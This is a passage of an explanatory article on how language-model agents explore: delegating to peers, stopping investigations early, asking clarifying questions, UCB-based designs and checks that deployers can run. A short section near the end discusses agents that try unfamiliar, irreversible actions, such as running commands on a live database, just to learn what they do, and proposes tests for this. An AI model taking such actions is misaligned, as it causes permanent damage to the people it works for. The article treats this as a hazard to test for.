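Delegating work to other agents is one such decision. In the simplest experiment from *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, an agent had to pass 50 easy arithmetic questions, one at a time, to Peer A or Peer B. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and Peer B 50%. The prompt listed each peer's record and included a note that a peer with very few attempts might be underexplored.

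Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each played 30 runs. They tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and give it nearly all the questions. In many runs, this was the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled on one peer early. UCB usually favoured the better peer while continuing to try the other.

An agent that sticks with the worse peer loses only about five correct answers in 50, and it can't always avoid this mistake. Even if it gave each peer 25 questions, the worse one would have the better record about one time in five.

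The result is harder to justify when Peer A was right only 10% of the time and Peer B 50%. In many runs, Qwen still gave Peer A nearly all its questions, which lost about 20 correct answers. A preference for the first name listed is a simpler explanation than the paper's, which is that Qwen overreacted to early results. The prompt always listed Peer A first, and Peer A got its first question wrong nine times out of ten, so overreacting would usually have turned Qwen away from it.

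A follow-up tested whether Qwen could use a better rule. One peer was now right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and a run counted as a lock-in if Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who applies the UCB rule | Runs locked onto the worse peer |
|---|---|
| Nobody (ordinary prompt) | 50% |
| Qwen, with the formula in its prompt | 23% |
| Software calculates the scores, Qwen chooses | 0% |
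| Software calculates the scores and chooses | 0% |

With the ordinary prompt, Qwen did no better than an agent that picks a peer by coin toss and stays with it. Qwen could act on the scores once it had them, so a large part of its difficulty was in calculating them.

In a larger experiment, ten copies of Qwen answered questions together. Each copy saw different passages, and only two passages contained the evidence. After five rounds of discussion, copies that chose their own partners gave exactly the right answer 22.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% when partners were random and 31.3% when an algorithm related to UCB chose them. The most useful partner changed from question to question, so sticking to one was especially harmful.

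Early commitment isn't always a mistake. In another group, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen was the most accurate of the three partners at the start, with 35% against 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral, although the paper describes GPT-5's behaviour as collapsing onto an arbitrary early favourite. When the partners were all fairly strong models, or identical copies of one model, the algorithm had little or no advantage in regret over agents that chose for themselves.

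### Stopping an investigation too soon

An agent that works alone also has to decide when it knows enough. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models three kinds of hidden rules to discover: the effects of symbols on a grid, a chain of changes to letter sequences, and the genetics of an alien species. The 33 human participants averaged 26.5 points out of 100, and the best model averaged 14.3.

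In the letter task, models that could choose when to stop made only 24% to 33% as many tool calls as they did when they had to run 50 experiments. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 6.4 points lower as a result. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in each of the other two tasks when it could choose when to stop. The paper attributes this gain to the fixed number of experiments being too small, but Gemini made fewer tool calls without the limit.

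Forcing an agent to continue does not reliably improve its results. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did best on the grid with 125 steps and slightly worse with 150. In genetics, it did best with only 25. It improved when the software periodically cleared its history and prompted it to reread its own notes, so part of the problem was evidently that it could not use a long record.

Luo and Zhang's team also found that GLM-4.5's word choices became more predictable over most of a run, and interpreted this as the model locking into early assumptions. An agent that is learning the rules would also become more certain, so this measure can't distinguish learning from locking in. All five models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may investigate for longer.

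### Asking the user

When instructions are unclear, an agent can explore by asking a question. The question takes up the user's time and produces no work by itself, so it is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does next.

Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models in early 2026, including many with its coding agent, Claude Code. During complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than its users interrupted it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether Claude asked when it lacked important information.

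How often an agent asks for clarification is a poor measure of its judgment. An agent that questions every instruction will catch all the unclear ones but also bother users whose instructions were complete. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for clarification, therefore scores decisions on both kinds of instruction. It found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how often they were right to ask. Its own agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the unclear instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases.

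*CONTRA* (2026) found both kinds of error in coding agents built on models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions. Another method generates several programs from the same request and asks a question wherever they behave differently, but many of its questions were unnecessary. Two programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

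The user must also be able to answer the agent's question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied reports of software faults and found that people could answer questions about behaviour they had observed, but not about the program's internal state. A question about the internal state might therefore target what the agent is most uncertain about and still give it no information.

Newer models ask fairly good questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client, and then had to build the software without further help. A separate copy of the agent, given the same conversation, answered questions about what the client wanted.

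GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions, and its software passed every test in 67% of the tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 5 were 84% and 63%. Across nine models, those that understood the client better also delivered working software more often (a correlation of 0.89), though a generally stronger model would probably do better at both. The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so the results show how well they ask when told to, but not whether they would ask unprompted.

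### Letting software do the exploring

A developer can also let an algorithm handle exploration and use the model for what it does well. Harris and Slivkins tested models on exploration and exploitation separately, and updated their results with GPT-5 models in February 2026.

GPT-5-mini made no mistakes on exploitation when each button had a fixed average reward. In a harder version, each button's reward depended on numbers shown on a screen, and the model had to work out the relationship from its record. With two buttons and two numbers, the GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size. With five of each, GPT-4o was right only about 60% of the time, even with the best summary of its record.

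In another version, the situations and actions were described in words and the rewards were nonlinear. Linear regression was right only 70% of the time, but it still clearly beat GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o could write and run code.

For exploration, the model proposed a short list of options, and UCB then chose among them for 1,000 rounds. In one task the options were films, and the rewards came from the ratings of 943 real users. The table shows the average total reward, out of a possible 1,000.

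| Who picks the list | 10 films | 19 films |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 735 | 675 |
| Qwen2.5 | 672 | 678 |
| Random choice | 570 | 600 |
| One random film from each genre | – | 617 |

Even small models produced much better lists of films than chance. A longer list did not always help, since UCB has to use rounds testing every film on it. The models also proposed useful titles for research papers from their abstracts, and sensible answers to philosophical questions. On the philosophical questions, the models scored 0.5 to 0.6 and the random baseline scored below 0.1. However, the baseline picked random points in a 384-dimensional space, which are almost never close to any given answer, so beating it is only weak evidence that the models explore well.

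Harris and Slivkins conclude that language models are useful for exploring large sets of options. However, the model listed the options before seeing any results, so it contributed prior knowledge and UCB did the directed exploration. UCB can never try an option the model leaves out, so a chemist who used this design with GPT-5.4 might never test an obscure ligand.

### Estimating what the model doesn't know

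Another design uses the model's predictions but calculates the information bonus outside the model. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of a model's uncertainty more data would remove. Similarly, in the chemistry and biology experiments, a tool with uncertainty estimates brought the models' choices closer to their stated intentions.

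The software first asks the model to predict a button's next reward. The variance of this prediction combines reducible uncertainty with irreducible noise. The software then adds an imagined observation to the record, with a result drawn from the model's own predictions, and asks again. If the model becomes more certain, some of the variance was reducible. The software tries several imagined observations, z, and keeps the one that lowers the variance most:

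reducible variance ≥ Var(reward | record) − min over z of E[ Var(reward | record, z, imagined result) ].

The right-hand side is only a lower limit because one extra observation rarely removes all the ignorance. For example, an ideal observer who knows nothing about a button expects a reward half the time. The variance of the reward is 0.25, of which 0.083 is reducible. One imagined press moves the prediction to 67% or 33%, which lowers the variance to 0.222, so the estimate of the reducible part is the difference, 0.028. After 49 rewards in 98 presses, the total variance is still 0.25, but the reducible part is 0.0025 and the estimate is only 0.00002. The estimate should fall as the observer learns, but it falls too fast, so a bonus based on it may disappear too early.

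The agent uses UCB with this estimate as the bonus, choosing the button with the largest Q + α·(reducible variance). A bonus based on total variance can make the agent choose a worse button forever. Suppose the agent has no uncertainty left about two buttons, one of which gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their variances are 0.16 and 0.24, so with α = 5 their scores are 1.6 and 1.8, and the agent always chooses the 60% button.

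Jayasekera and colleagues tested both bonuses with Qwen2.5-14B on the five-button task, where the best button's success rate was 20 percentage points higher than the others'. The table shows the average regret per round when the midpoint between those two rates was 50% or 70%, and how often a player abandoned the best button in the second half of the game.

| Rule | Regret, midpoint 50% | Regret, midpoint 70% | Best button abandoned |
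|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0% |
| Greedy | 0.101 | 0.085 | 46% and 37% |
| Qwen chooses, with instructions | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0% |
| Total variance, α = 2 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 30% |
| Reducible variance, α = 2 | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0% |
| Total variance, α = 5 | 0.100 | 0.151 | 70% |
| Reducible variance, α = 5 | 0.124 | 0.092 | 0% |

The last column is good evidence for using reducible variance instead of total variance. The case for preferring reducible variance to a well-written prompt is weaker, because Qwen also never abandoned the best button when it followed instructions, and regret varied widely between games.

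The method also assumes that the model treats evidence roughly as an ideal observer would. For instance, the order of past results shouldn't matter, so the software shuffles the record and averages the predictions, which requires many extra calls. If a model misjudges how much evidence a record contains, as nine open models did with coin tosses, the error would carry over to the bonus.

A simpler design has the agent explore first and do the task afterwards. *Look Before You Leap* gives the agent a fixed number of steps to explore before it learns its task. This limits the time spent exploring, but the agent can't yet know which information it will need.

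### When exploring costs too much

In most bandit experiments, the only penalty for a bad choice is a lower reward in that round. Real exploration also takes time and money. One of Harris and Slivkins's experiments took more than six hours and cost about $70 when they let GPT-4 run code, compared with under five minutes and a few dollars without code.

The algorithm that chose partners for the ten copies of Qwen worked best with a moderate exploration bonus. It did worse than random choice when the bonus was very small, and when the bonus was large it kept consulting unfamiliar partners after it had enough evidence.

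The more serious risk is permanent damage. An agent might learn what a command does by running it on a live database, or find out whether a supplier is reliable by paying in advance. With six choices left, trying option B gains an average of 0.9. If trying it also carries a 1% chance of permanent damage, it is worthwhile only when that damage amounts to a loss of less than 90.

UCB has no term for permanent damage. Its bonus is largest for the least familiar action, which may also be the action whose side effects the agent knows least about. Unfamiliarity is a reason to try an action when mistakes do little harm, but if a mistake would be permanent, the agent has reason to test on a copy, read the documentation or ask someone first.

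Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most agent actions in Anthropic's study were low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction could not be undone. The low average risk is only partly reassuring, because one irreversible action can outweigh thousands of harmless ones. People also supervised complex tasks less. The Decoder reports that 87% of tool calls for simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% for complex ones.

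### Checks before relying on a model

A deployer can test for these problems in a simulation of the real task where the best option is known. The simulation should use the same prompt, tools and record format as the deployed model, because small changes in wording can change how much a model explores.

It helps to first run two simple programs on the task, a greedy policy and a known exploring algorithm such as UCB or Thompson sampling. If the greedy policy does about as well over the number of decisions the model will face, exploration hardly matters for this task, and the remaining checks are less urgent. If the exploring algorithm does much better, its results are a reasonable standard for the model.

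The next check is to shuffle the options' names and positions independently while keeping their payoffs the same. A model that keeps choosing Peer A after the two peers swap records is choosing by name. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy for this. Wang and colleagues warn that the added noise may produce badly formatted answers instead of exploration.

The deployer can give the model the same records in every game, but tell it in some games that one decision remains and in others that many do. A sensible model will try the less familiar option more often when many decisions remain. If it chooses that option 20% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, about 40 games of each length will usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a smaller difference takes many more games. Some games should include an unfamiliar option that the prompt says can't be undone, to check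 that the model doesn't try it just to learn more.

Finally, the deployer should count early lock-ins, because an average score can hide them. The deployer should define a lock-in beforehand, for example as choosing a worse option in most of the last ten rounds. Thirty runs are enough to detect a failure rate of 50%, but even if none of them lock in, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs with no lock-ins.

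With an open-weight model, there may be earlier warning signs. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) runs the same input several times and compares the model's activations at the same step across runs. If they are already very similar, the model has probably settled on one interpretation. That interpretation may still be right, but a deployer could compare the step at which the model settles with how much evidence it has seen by then.
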